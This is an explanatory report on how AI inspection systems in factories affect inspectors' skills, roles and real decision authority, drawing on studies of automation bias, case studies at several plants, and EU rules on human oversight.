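How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the repeated experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% of the last problems right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who had not used it. The groups had done about equally well in the test beforehand. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who prefer to be given answers may also give up sooner.

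People don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, so the gap is not skill erosion in the usual sense. It could come from a difference in practice, because the control group spent those minutes practising and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while the AI group missed much of that practice. People in the AI group may also have become less willing to make an effort. The higher skip rates support this second explanation, since a wrong answer carried no penalty and skipping saved only the effort of trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take.

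An inspector could react the same way when the algorithm goes down mid-shift, and look at each part too briefly. That could let defects through for an hour without any lasting loss of skill. The effect might be weaker in inspectors, who have to sign for the parts, than in online workers on a flat fee. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use.

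Research on calculators suggests that skill loss does not inevitably build up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas Liu and colleagues' assistant would do the entire problem. Similarly, some inspection aids measure a scratch and leave the inspector to decide whether it matters, while others display the decision itself, such as "reject".

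### Which skills fade first

The evidence from these fields suggests that skills fade at different rates, depending on what kind they are:

| Kind of skill | Evidence of decline | Closest part of quality work |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual (spotting the target) | A possible drop within three months in Poland, none over three years in Japan | Searching a part for dents and cracks |
| Diagnostic (working out what is wrong and what comes next) | A clear loss after four months without practice, and frequent errors among pilots used to automation | Tracing a repeated defect to its cause, adjusting a process |
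| Manual (handling equipment) | Little loss after four months, some rustiness after years of automation | Tilting a part under a lamp, guiding an ultrasonic probe |

The perceptual comparison is the most direct for inspectors because colonoscopy and surface inspection both involve searching for rare, varied and sometimes faint irregularities. It is also the least settled, because the results from Poland and Japan conflict. Nobody can say with confidence whether a year of scoring or screening makes an inspector worse at search, and inspectors on a screening line lose far more practice than either group of doctors did.

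The evidence of decline is stronger for diagnosis, but it comes from a job less similar to industrial quality work. It probably applies best to operators who accept recommended settings, because they too must keep track of a process that a machine is running. It is also consistent with the accounting case, where people could still enter figures but no longer knew which steps the task required. Deciding what to do with a single part is partly perceptual, as in recognising a dent, but it also depends on understanding the rest of the process well enough to know that later machining will remove the dent.

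Manual skill seems the least likely to decline, at least for people who learned it thoroughly before the automation arrived. In NDT, however, manual skill is hard to separate from interpretation. A technician moving an ultrasonic probe adjusts its angle in response to the signal, so someone who has stopped interpreting signals may move the probe smoothly and still miss the flaw. A plant that tests only whether its technicians can still operate the equipment is testing the skill they are least likely to have lost.

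## How do the inspector's job and role clarity change?

An inspection algorithm immediately changes what inspectors do all day, and the skills they keep depend on that work. At the Turkish kitchen-appliance maker Silverline, operators used to scan every surface of each cooker hood by eye. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot station that took over the scanning. A robot arm moves a camera over the glass and metal, and an algorithm marks possible defects on a screen and sounds an alert. The operator looks at the marked spots and decides whether to accept or reject the hood.

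A check now takes 61 seconds instead of 82, and the station needs one operator instead of three. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the hood 82% less often. The algorithm is right about 85% of the time, and most of its errors are false alarms on white hoods, where lit icons on the control panel look like damage. The developers accepted this error rate for the pilot because the operator verifies every flagged spot. Verification keeps sound hoods from being rejected, but an operator who rarely looks at the hood is unlikely to find a defect that the algorithm did not flag.

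The remaining operator therefore does much less searching and mainly judges what the system flags. Ünal and colleagues do not report what the other two operators did next.

### Who gets the new work

*Artificial intelligence-based system for product inspection in manufacturing (ID3)*, a case study for the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a smaller change at a German factory that makes circuit breakers and switches. An automated X-ray test there already checked solder points that are hard to see from outside. Workers had to follow every alarm with a slow manual test that took a lot of concentration, and many alarms were false. The company added an algorithm that estimates whether an alarm is real, and workers now test only the parts it rates as likely faulty. They do the same task as before but less often, and they spend less time at a screen and more on other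 work.

The jobs around the inspectors changed more. The company created a new team of business and IT experts to develop and look after its systems. Its maintenance teams now need the most extra training, and managers plan production differently. Only trained technology experts may change a system, and only some operators have that qualification.

Somebody has to decide how likely a fault must be before a part goes to the manual test. If an engineer raises that threshold from 30% to 50%, every part with a fault probability between those values skips the test without an inspector making a decision about it. This seemingly technical adjustment decides what happens to many parts at once. An inspector without access to the settings has lost some influence over quality, even if the work at the bench feels the same.

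Another new task is correcting the algorithm, which often falls to the people who used to do the work themselves. The clearest account is *Transition to Human-AI Work*, in which Ruissalo followed a Finnish accounting firm through 66 interviews over two years as it introduced software that predicts the account and tax codes for purchase invoices. The software lists its low-confidence predictions, accountants confirm or correct them, and the corrections become training data. The accountants also monitor the software's performance and can switch it off for a client where it does badly.

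The accountants told Ruissalo that they were doing the same work and getting through more of it, although reviewing exceptions, supervising a system and teaching it sounds like a richer job than typing in codes. An inspector who relabels wrongly flagged images would be in a similar position, supplying the judgement the algorithm learns from while the production target stays the same or goes up.

The accountants' work was most demanding in the first months, when the software made so many mistakes that they had to examine almost everything. This made them better at explaining why an invoice needed a particular code, and the developers depended on those explanations. Once the software worked, regular contact with the developers ended. Accountants now checked the high-confidence predictions at the end of the process, in a report that showed the final values without the invoices. Some wondered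 whether they had begun to take the software's suggestions for granted. A plant that judged the new job during a troublesome pilot could therefore overestimate how much thinking it would involve a year later.

Newcomers may lose the most. According to EU-OSHA, the German inspectors will probably keep their skill because they still perform the test, but inexperienced workers could find that skill hard to acquire. Nobody tested either prediction. The company also said that there are now fewer jobs that unqualified staff can learn with minimal training.

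Some aids take over tedious work. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for quality workers at LEGO, who measure parts and often rotate between jobs. Many parts look nearly identical or almost symmetrical, so it is easy to measure them in the wrong place. The worker puts a part on a table, a camera recognises the part and its orientation, and arrows show where to measure. Workers had less need to consult manuals or supervisors and could plan their measuring more independently.

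Elmqvist and colleagues argue that this takes no skill away, because nobody could learn to tell thousands of near-identical parts apart. The argument is convincing for recognising a part but less so for knowing where to measure, since a worker who follows arrows may never learn why one dimension matters more than another. Nobody followed the workers over a longer period to find out whether this happens.

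### What managers say and what workers say

Most descriptions of these jobs come from people who don't do them. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes a GE Appliances plant in Georgia and quotes two managers but no line workers. If a camera there detects an error, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music. This is about level 7 on the ten-level scale described earlier, because the system acts and then informs people. Stopping a line costs $300 to $500 a minute, according to Bill Good, the company's vice president of manufacturing. The worker who responds has to deal with the error while those costs add up.

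Managers' work has changed too. Plant managers can start the day with an AI-generated report on where problems might be and how to solve them. From headquarters, Good can see which machines are down and which parts a plant is scrapping. He used to phone plant managers to ask how they were running, and now he asks "Why are you running so poorly?" Operators might experience the same data as help or as surveillance.

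Good also says that AI has narrowed the gap between manufacturing veterans and people with five years on the job. Newer staff may be solving problems that used to need a veteran, or the plant may be consulting its veterans less. Both could be true, and the people on the line would know better than head office. PYMNTS's *800 AI Agents Now Run GE Appliances’ Factory Floor* reports, also from a company announcement, that the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, let workers query production data without waiting for a data scientist. That could give operators more say in diagnosing a process, if they are among those workers and have time to query the data.

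The four factory cases differ a good deal in how much they reveal about workers' own views:

| Factory | What managers, developers or researchers say | What workers say |
|---|---|---|
| Silverline | Operators keep the accept-or-reject decision and can focus on more valuable work | Less noise and physical effort, but several felt less engaged and were wary of leaving quality decisions to AI |
| German X-ray line | Inspectors will probably keep their skill and have more control over their time | Positive feedback, mostly relayed by the company; some found the constant learning hard |
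| LEGO | The aid removes a lookup, not a skill | They rejected augmented-reality glasses in favour of a display |
| GE Appliances | Problems come to light sooner, and experience matters less | No line worker quoted |

Silverline's operators agreed with the developers about effort but less about engagement. Their ratings of mental demand fell significantly. Their confidence in their ability to do the job barely changed, from 5.13 to 4.95, while their scores for readiness to use technology fell from 3.18 to 2.88 after working with the system. Ünal and colleagues do not say how many operators answered, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. Still, a job can become both less tiring and less absorbing, and a plant that measured only workload would miss the second change.

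The German evidence is detailed but limited. EU-OSHA's case studies each draw on at most five interviews, including some with managers and technical staff, and the X-ray system was new at the time. The claim that workers gained control over their time holds only if inspectors can choose what to do with the hours saved, rather than being sent to another station by a supervisor. Workers at the factory also reported some fear of losing their jobs to automation, though not specifically because of this system.

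### Measuring autonomy and clarity

Questionnaires can record workers' views more systematically, provided they measure the right thing. In *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025) used the Work Design Questionnaire, in which people rate statements about their job on a five-point scale. It separately measures autonomy over scheduling (when to do things and in what order), methods (how to do them) and decisions. Separate scores are useful because automation can affect each kind of autonomy differently. An inspector whose parts now arrive at the machine's pace may lose control of the schedule but still decide the disposition of each part.

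Role clarity is usually measured by asking people whether they know what others expect of them, which areas they are responsible for and how much authority they have. None of the 12 job characteristics that Wolffgramm and colleagues measured covers this, so a plant that used the same set would need additional questions to measure role clarity.

An inspector can keep autonomy and lose role clarity. Suppose an inspector may accept or reject any flagged part, in any order and by any method. All three autonomy scores would be high. But suppose also that the plant has not said whether it will judge the inspector by escaped defects, agreement with the algorithm or parts per hour, or whether the inspector is responsible for parts that the algorithm passed. The inspector would not know what counts as a good decision. Written rules on who decides may help, though practice can depart from them.

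Ruissalo saw a risk that roles at the accounting firm could drift because nobody had clearly defined the responsibilities around the software. Some newer recruits saw it as one more panel on the screen and did not recognise it as a separate system. If people don't know which entries the software produced, they will struggle to know which ones they are supposed to question.

Ratings also depend on what people are used to. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) describes the work psychologist Ulich's distinction between objective autonomy, the choices a person actually has, and subjective autonomy, the choices they perceive. Someone who has spent years following a strict checklist may give a new job a 4 where a colleague from a toolroom gives the same job a 2. It is therefore safer to compare each person's answers before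 and after a change, and to observe what they get to decide.

### Forty students and a robot arm

Wolffgramm and colleagues made that kind of comparison in a laboratory. Forty Dutch students, most of them studying technical subjects, played operators at a company that makes customised keyboards. For each keyboard, they had to scan a barcode, collect 40 keys, put them in place and check the result, without errors and within seven and a half minutes. Each student built five keyboards by hand, then the same five with a collaborative robot, an arm designed to work safely next to people. The robot could fetch keyboards, scan barcodes, collect keys and inspect the finished product.

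Chance decided which of three production units each student joined. The units differed in decision latitude, meaning how much the operator could change about the robot's work:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator could change | Only when to pause the robot | Also its speed and its tasks | Also its program |
| Operators | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Valid pairs of questionnaires | 9 | 10 | 9 |
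| Autonomy compared with manual work | All three kinds fell sharply | Scheduling and methods fell, decisions rose | Fell for many, rose considerably for some |
| Job characteristics (of 12) that rose for at least half | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Passed all awareness tests | 9 of 15 | 5 of 13 | 8 of 12 |
| Passed most complacency checks | 6 of 15 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Keyboards built faster than by hand | 16 of 75 | 28 of 64 | 21 of 59 |

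In the second unit, job complexity rose for most operators while task variety stayed the same. In the third, both rose for most operators. The awareness tests measured whether operators had noticed important information, understood the situation and could predict what would happen next. To check for complacency, the researchers programmed the robot to bring some wrong keys, and an operator passed a check by leaving those keys alone.

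Operators who could only pause the robot rarely did. Ten of the 15 said afterwards that this option was too limited, and one described adapting to the system rather than having the system adapt to them. The robot was slow and seemed reliable, so their attention wandered and most picked up wrong keys.

When operators in the second unit could control the robot's speed, 12 of the 13 increased it and then struggled to keep up. They had the worst results on awareness and complacency, even though their sense of autonomy over decisions had gone up. Workers with a production target may use their freedom to put themselves under more pressure, and a plant that looked only at autonomy scores would miss this.

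Operators in the third unit appear the most alert, but this is partly because some of them deleted the step that fetched the wrong keys, so the robot passed the check for them. Finding and removing a fault is good quality work, arguably better than catching its effects each time, but it doesn't show that the operators were watching closely. The numbers are also small. If latitude made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the third unit and the other two combined would still occur about 8% of the time.

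Wide latitude helped some operators and burdened others. Half of those in the third unit changed a program, and the other half said they hadn't because of the time limit. When two operators made changes without help, the robot skipped keys or stopped in unexpected places. Of the 12 operators, two improved both their performance and their experience of the work, while three hardly improved on either.

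Only nine people in that unit returned usable questionnaires, so one or two different answers could change what "most operators" reported. The participants were also students with little or no recent experience of such robots, and each session lasted at most 45 minutes. An operator with six months to learn the program might find the same freedom much less of a burden, or might stop using it. Everyone did the manual session first, so practice probably also made the robot look somewhat better than it was.

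### A burden or a resource

Psychologists can explain the mixed results in the third unit with Warr's "vitamin model". In this model, which Niehaus and colleagues describe, job control resembles a vitamin that does harm in very small and very large amounts. Other models they review treat more control as always better. None of these models specifies the best amount for a particular job, so the vitamin model can fit almost any result unless a researcher specifies that amount beforehand.

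Their review also explains how the same technology can help one worker and harm another. Automation is a resource when it takes over heavy or repetitive tasks and helps workers make difficult decisions. It becomes a burden when it restricts their control, or leaves them to watch a system and step in only when it fails. The filter at the German factory has been a resource so far because it removed tedious tests. If managers responded by doubling the number of parts per inspector, the same filter would become a burden.

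Niehaus and colleagues analysed responses from 6,153 of the more than 8,000 employees in a 2019 German telephone survey. Employees rated how often technology gave them instructions, for example about the next step, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Manufacturing workers averaged 2.41 for computer and communication systems, the highest of the five occupational groups, and 2.20 for machines, the lowest.

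Across all occupations, people who received more instructions reported more repetition and less influence over how they organised their work, how fast they worked and how they approached a task. These links were weak. Someone one standard deviation above average on instructions from computer systems scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on freedom to organise work and 0.18 higher on repetition. More instructions from machines were also associated with more information overload and physical exhaustion, while instructions from computer systems were not linked to exhaustion.

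The survey cannot show that the technology reduced anyone's control, because each person answered only once. Employers may be more likely to install instruction-giving systems where jobs are already repetitive. Only about 16% of the people approached took part. The researchers weighted the answers by age, sex and education, but people with little control over their working day may also have been harder to reach. Much of the technology it covered was not AI, and the data are older than most of the inspection systems described here.

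Niehaus and colleagues also limited their analysis to people who were still employed, as most surveys of working conditions do. At a station like Silverline's, a survey taken after the change would include the remaining operator but not the two who no longer work there.

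## Who has the final say when the inspector and the algorithm disagree?

Silverline's remaining operator still decides whether each cooker hood passes, but rarely looks at anything the algorithm has not marked. In a job like this, the person with the right to decide may not control the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority, which someone can have without the right to decide.

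A boss who can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but knows little about the options, has good reason not to reverse it, because the alternative might be worse. As long as the two want roughly the same thing, the boss approves the proposal, and the subordinate has in effect made the decision.

An inspector who signs off an algorithm's output is in the boss's position. Let i be the chance that the inspector finds out independently what condition a part is in, and s the chance that the algorithm has a usable answer. Suppose the disposition the inspector would choose is worth B, and the algorithm's is worth on average a fraction α of that. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the inspector can then expect

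iB + (1 − i)sαB

before subtracting the effort of finding out. With i at 0.3 and s at 0.95, the inspector's own knowledge settles 30% of the parts, and the algorithm's answer settles 66.5%. The inspector's signature is on all of them.

An algorithm's threshold for accepting parts reflects the interests of the people who set it. An engineer under pressure to reduce scrap may choose a threshold that lets doubtful parts through, and an inspector who approves those parts without examining them is carrying out the engineer's preference.

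### Signing a report that software wrote

An inspector who signs a software-generated list of weld flaws has the right to change any line. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency as two reasons people don't use such rights. One of their examples is the external member of a thesis jury who gets involved only once the thesis is finished, and by then usually has to accept it. If a full check of one weld report takes 12 minutes and 80 reports arrive in an eight-hour shift, the inspector can fully check at most half of them.

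People can also defer to an algorithm when they can see evidence that it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots followed it. Pilots using a traditional checklist had the same right to decide, and 25% of them made the same mistake.

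A case from drug manufacturing shows that people can review every output and still miss an algorithm's errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European client that used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, incidents in which production had departed from its procedures. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A periodic review then compared several months of ratings by site and found that the tool had rated all of one site's incidents medium or low. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, while this one did packaging. When the tool did not find words such as "sterile", it rated the incident low or medium, and some of those incidents should have been rated high.

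The quality team could have rejected any of these ratings, but it saw them one at a time, and the error was visible only when they were viewed together. The account comes from one consultant, who gives no figures and does not name the client, but it fits Aghion and Tirole's argument well because the client regained control once it had information that individual reviewers lacked. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site not included in its training.

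Giving inspectors a firmer right to decide might make them check more carefully. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to a person working with an AI. In a simple version, the person's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 − s when the AI has the final say and 1 − βs when the person has it. Here s is the chance that the AI finds the right answer, and β measures how well the AI's choice suits the person compared with their own. When β is below 1, the person therefore puts in more effort if they have the final say.

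With s at 0.9 and β at 0.5, giving the person the final say raises their checking effort from 0.10 to 0.55. With β at 1, their effort stays at 0.10. In this model, the right to decide makes people check more only if they would lose something by accepting the AI's choice.

The model also implies that a mediocre AI can be worse than none. Suppose the person and the plant want the same outcome. Working alone, the person makes a full effort and always finds the right answer. With an AI that finds it half the time, the person makes half the effort, and between them they find it 75% of the time. These numbers come from assumptions about how burdensome effort is, not from any workplace. The model leaves out blame, which could keep inspectors checking even a very good algorithm.

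### How the final say can move

A plant can reduce an inspector's effective authority without changing the job description, by making it harder to disagree with the algorithm. Some of the arrangements below exist in factories, while the effects of others on inspectors are a matter of inference:

| Arrangement | What the inspector must do to disagree | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Choose a different disposition | Siemens workers judged every image with a score beside it |
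| Default | Notice a problem and change the answer | The drug manufacturer's quality team approved ratings that the tool had filled in |
| Override with a reason | Write an explanation | Inference for inspection; Amazon's reported plans for tracking manual changes to warehouse staffing are the nearest case |
| Override with a supervisor's approval | Persuade someone who may not have seen the part | Inference |
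| Automatic disposition | Nothing, because the part never arrives | Unflagged circuit boards move straight to the next process step |

The best record of a team moving from treating an algorithm's predictions as advice towards accepting them by default comes from office work. The accountants Ruissalo followed at first examined almost every prediction, but later checked most of them in a final report, without the invoices. They could still correct any entry, but they had less information to help them spot errors.

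Plants have good reasons to ask inspectors for an explanation when they override the algorithm. Engineers can use the explanations to find weaknesses in the algorithm, and auditors can trace what happened to a part. But the extra work will probably discourage inspectors from disagreeing, even if nobody intended that. The effect should be smaller where inspectors also have to explain why they agreed with the algorithm.

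Once a supervisor has to approve every override, the inspector can recommend departing from the algorithm but no longer has formal authority to do so. The inspector's effective authority then depends on what the supervisor knows. If the inspector brings a photograph and a measurement, a busy supervisor may approve nearly every request, and the inspector still decides in practice. If the supervisor sees only a score of 96 out of 100, the algorithm's answer will usually stand. A plant could find out which is happening by counting how many requests its supervisors turn down.

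Adding a second person does not necessarily make the inspector careless. Bertović also ran an experiment in which some people evaluated test data believing that someone else would repeat the task after them. They put in as much effort as people working alone, although she had expected them to put in less.

Plants do not have to adopt these arrangements in order. A screening line automates the disposition of unflagged parts from its first day, while an inspector still decides about flagged ones. Later changes, such as a higher threshold for sending alarms to a manual test, can be very hard to notice.

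Letting the algorithm alone decide what happens to a part can also be reasonable. As Niehaus and colleagues explain, Parasuraman and colleagues accepted even full automation of decisions if people did not need to step in when the system failed, or had time to respond. That condition is probably met for a barely visible mark on a panel that nobody will see, but it is not met for a crack in a part that leaves the plant within the hour.

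### Who answers for the signature

The person who signs off may have to answer for errors they could not have found. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. An inspector who stamps a batch could easily end up in that position, especially if most of the parts never reached the inspection bench.

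How much blame is fair depends on what the inspector could have done. Imagine that a crack is missing from a software report and an inspector signs it:

- If the inspector had time to open the image but did not, Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias and compare it to negligence.
- If the inspector saw the crack and left it out because the software had not listed it, they call this strong automation bias. Their objection is that the inspector has deferred to the software and given up a duty to exercise judgement.
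- If the inspector had 20 seconds per report, or no access to the image, this is not automation bias on their account, because the inspector had no reasonable chance to find and use the contrary evidence.

In the last case, whoever set the pace or withheld the image bears much of the responsibility. Jovchevski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about military analysts who reportedly spent only seconds on each target an AI had proposed, attributing the resulting errors to wrongful use of the system. Factory investigators would need to know how long the inspector had and what was on the screen, since the signature looks the same in all three cases. They would also need to look beyond the inspector, as Bertović did in a risk assessment of mechanised NDT that traced possible failures to people, technology and the organisation.

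Requiring an inspector's signature can also give the inspector power. If a batch cannot leave without it, a manager who disagrees has to persuade the inspector or openly find someone else to sign. European medicines law, for example, requires a Qualified Person to certify each batch before release. But inspectors have this power only if they can refuse in practice, which requires time to examine the evidence, somewhere to hold the batch, and protection against punishment for delaying it. Without these, an inspector is still exposed to blame in the way Elish describes but has little power to stop a batch.

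Regulators can also hold the company responsible. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a drug manufacturer a warning letter in April 2026 that cited "overreliance on artificial intelligence". The manufacturer had used AI agents to write specifications, procedures and master production records without adequate human review.

### Does the EU AI Act cover product inspection?

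The human oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

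Most product inspection probably falls outside these articles. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires a third-party assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified that a safety component is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Its introductory text excludes from safety functions any system that deals solely with "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". A camera that detects scratches on cooker hoods is therefore not high-risk.

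An algorithm that looks for cracks in brake parts is a harder case, because a missed crack could kill someone. But the definition covers components of a product, and the algorithm stays in the factory when the brake leaves, so it is more naturally a component of the inspection machine. A lawyer could still argue that its failure endangers people, and the exclusion for quality control would not help the manufacturer, because this inspection is about safety. The manufacturer seems to have the stronger argument, though the wording leaves some doubt.

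AI that protects people around a machine is easier to classify. EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, cites an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects humans as examples. The 2026 amendment moves the main technical requirements for such systems from the AI Act to the EU's Machinery Regulation.

| System | Probable status | When the main duties start |
|---|---|---|
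| Camera that grades scratches | Not high-risk | Never, under these rules |
| Algorithm that finds cracks in brake parts | Probably not high-risk, but open to argument | August 2028 at the earliest |
| Vision system that stops a machine when a person comes near | High-risk if a third party must assess it | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Software that evaluates inspectors' performance | High-risk, because the 2024 Act lists this use in its Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

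The last row matters for quality work because the same software can assess inspectors as well as parts. A system that counts each inspector's overrides and feeds the count into an appraisal could be high-risk for that reason, even if checking parts for scratches would not make it so.

The legislators set these later dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for uses listed in Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In December 2026, therefore, no inspector can yet rely on Article 14, even when working with a high-risk system.

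A weaker duty also applies to ordinary inspection systems. Employers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but since the 2026 amendment they have not had to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Human reviewers in drug manufacturing

The rules proposed for medicines are much more specific about the reviewer. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI to their good manufacturing practice rules for consultation. *Annex 22* covers models in critical applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, which would include an algorithm that accepts or rejects vials. In these applications, it would allow only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input.

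The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) told industry representatives that the annex was being revised. According to Pharmaceutical Online, EMA expected a final version by the end of 2026, but the annex was still a draft on 4 November.

Under the draft, if a person makes the decision and the manufacturer has therefore tested the model less thoroughly, the manufacturer must describe the person's responsibility in writing, keep records, and monitor the person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Depending on how critical the process is, the person may have to review or test every output. Bhandari calls this a trade in which the manufacturer tests the model less but has to show that the reviewer is reliable.

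The trade places the most responsibility on reviewers where the manufacturer knows least about the model. Monitoring their performance is a safeguard, but measuring consistency isn't enough, because a reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent. The quality team at Bhandari's client might have scored very well on consistency alone. The manufacturer would have to know how often reviewers reject wrong outputs.

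Another clause in the draft could help show whether inspectors lose skill. It requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer must know how well that process performs. If the process is manual inspection, the manufacturer must measure the inspectors' unaided performance before introducing the model.

The draft also suggests that a model could mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Whoever sets that limit strongly influences which cases people decide. The draft gives responsibility for the acceptance criteria to an expert in the process, who may not be the inspector at the bench.

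EMA may relax the exclusion of generative AI from critical applications. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the programme of a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, includes the questions of what human oversight these systems would still need if manufacturers added technical safeguards, and whether that oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability.

### What works councils can negotiate

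Works councils, which represent employees in Germany and several other European countries, have rights that do not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires an employer to inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and to discuss the effects on employees. A council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

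The council's strongest right concerns monitoring. An employer generally needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. This rule would normally cover an inspection system that logs overrides by name, but it might not cover one that stores nothing about individual inspectors, even if the system took over most of their decisions.

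This right gives the council a say over how the system monitors inspectors, but not directly over who decides about a part. A council can still use it to bargain. It might agree to the override log only if supervisors do not use it in appraisals, or if inspectors can hold a doubtful batch without prior approval. Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, employers will also have to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the representatives will not gain a veto from this.

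### Finding out who decides

European unions and employers' organisations have also agreed on a principle of "human in control", which Niehaus and colleagues describe as a demand for guaranteed human control over machines and AI at work. But from their German survey, they conclude that a substantial part of automation takes over decisions and leaves people to carry them out. The survey measured how often people received instructions from technology, but did not record who had the final say when a worker disagreed.

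A plant can check who has the final say by examining cases where the inspector and the algorithm disagree. Suppose an inspector records a verdict on 200 parts before seeing the algorithm's, and the two differ on 20. If the final disposition matches the algorithm's verdict on 18 of those, the inspector had formal authority over all 200 parts but prevailed in only two disagreements. Almog's freelancers became more accurate by giving way, so doing so often is not in itself a sign of poor work.

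When inspectors sign reports without first recording a verdict, the plant can compare how often they refuse to sign with an independent estimate of the software's error rate. If 2% of reports contain an error that should stop a signature, an inspector who has signed 500 in a row has probably approved about ten faulty reports.

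## When is losing the skill a real loss?

If an algorithm is usually right and inspectors usually defer to it, managers may reasonably ask why they should pay to keep inspectors good at working without it. The answer depends on how often the plant will need that skill, how serious a mistake would be and who would bear the consequences.

### The case for letting it go

Practising without the algorithm takes inspectors' time and can let more defective parts through. If the algorithm catches 93% of defective parts and an inspector working alone catches 75%, unaided practice on the live line lets 18 more escape for every 100 defective parts inspected. A plant with a dependable algorithm and a product that never changes would be accepting those losses to maintain a skill it hardly uses. Overriding a more accurate algorithm can also make results worse. At Siemens, the algorithm did better alone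 than workers who saw only its score.

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that people can do less of the work while results improve. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the AI group, software scored the X-rays for risk, sent them to one radiologist or two depending on the score, and marked suspicious spots. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

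| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The result was still enough to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, which was the trial's main aim.

The rise in detection is also hard to interpret. The percentages and counts together imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is about 76 more, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The improvement also held for invasive cancers, which makes it harder to dismiss. A factory algorithm could similarly find more scratches that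 break the written standard without preventing many failures in use.

A radiologist still read every woman's X-rays, so the trial supports reducing the number of readings but not removing skilled readers. It also measured how well radiologists and software performed together, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists' unaided reading changed.

### When a person makes the result worse

Experiments across a wider range of tasks also support the efficiency case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone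 (g = −0.23).

Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same procedure and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
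| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the efficiency case for relying on the algorithm is strongest where inspectors are already much worse than it is. Where they are better, losing skill would worsen both their own verdicts and their decisions about when to override the algorithm.

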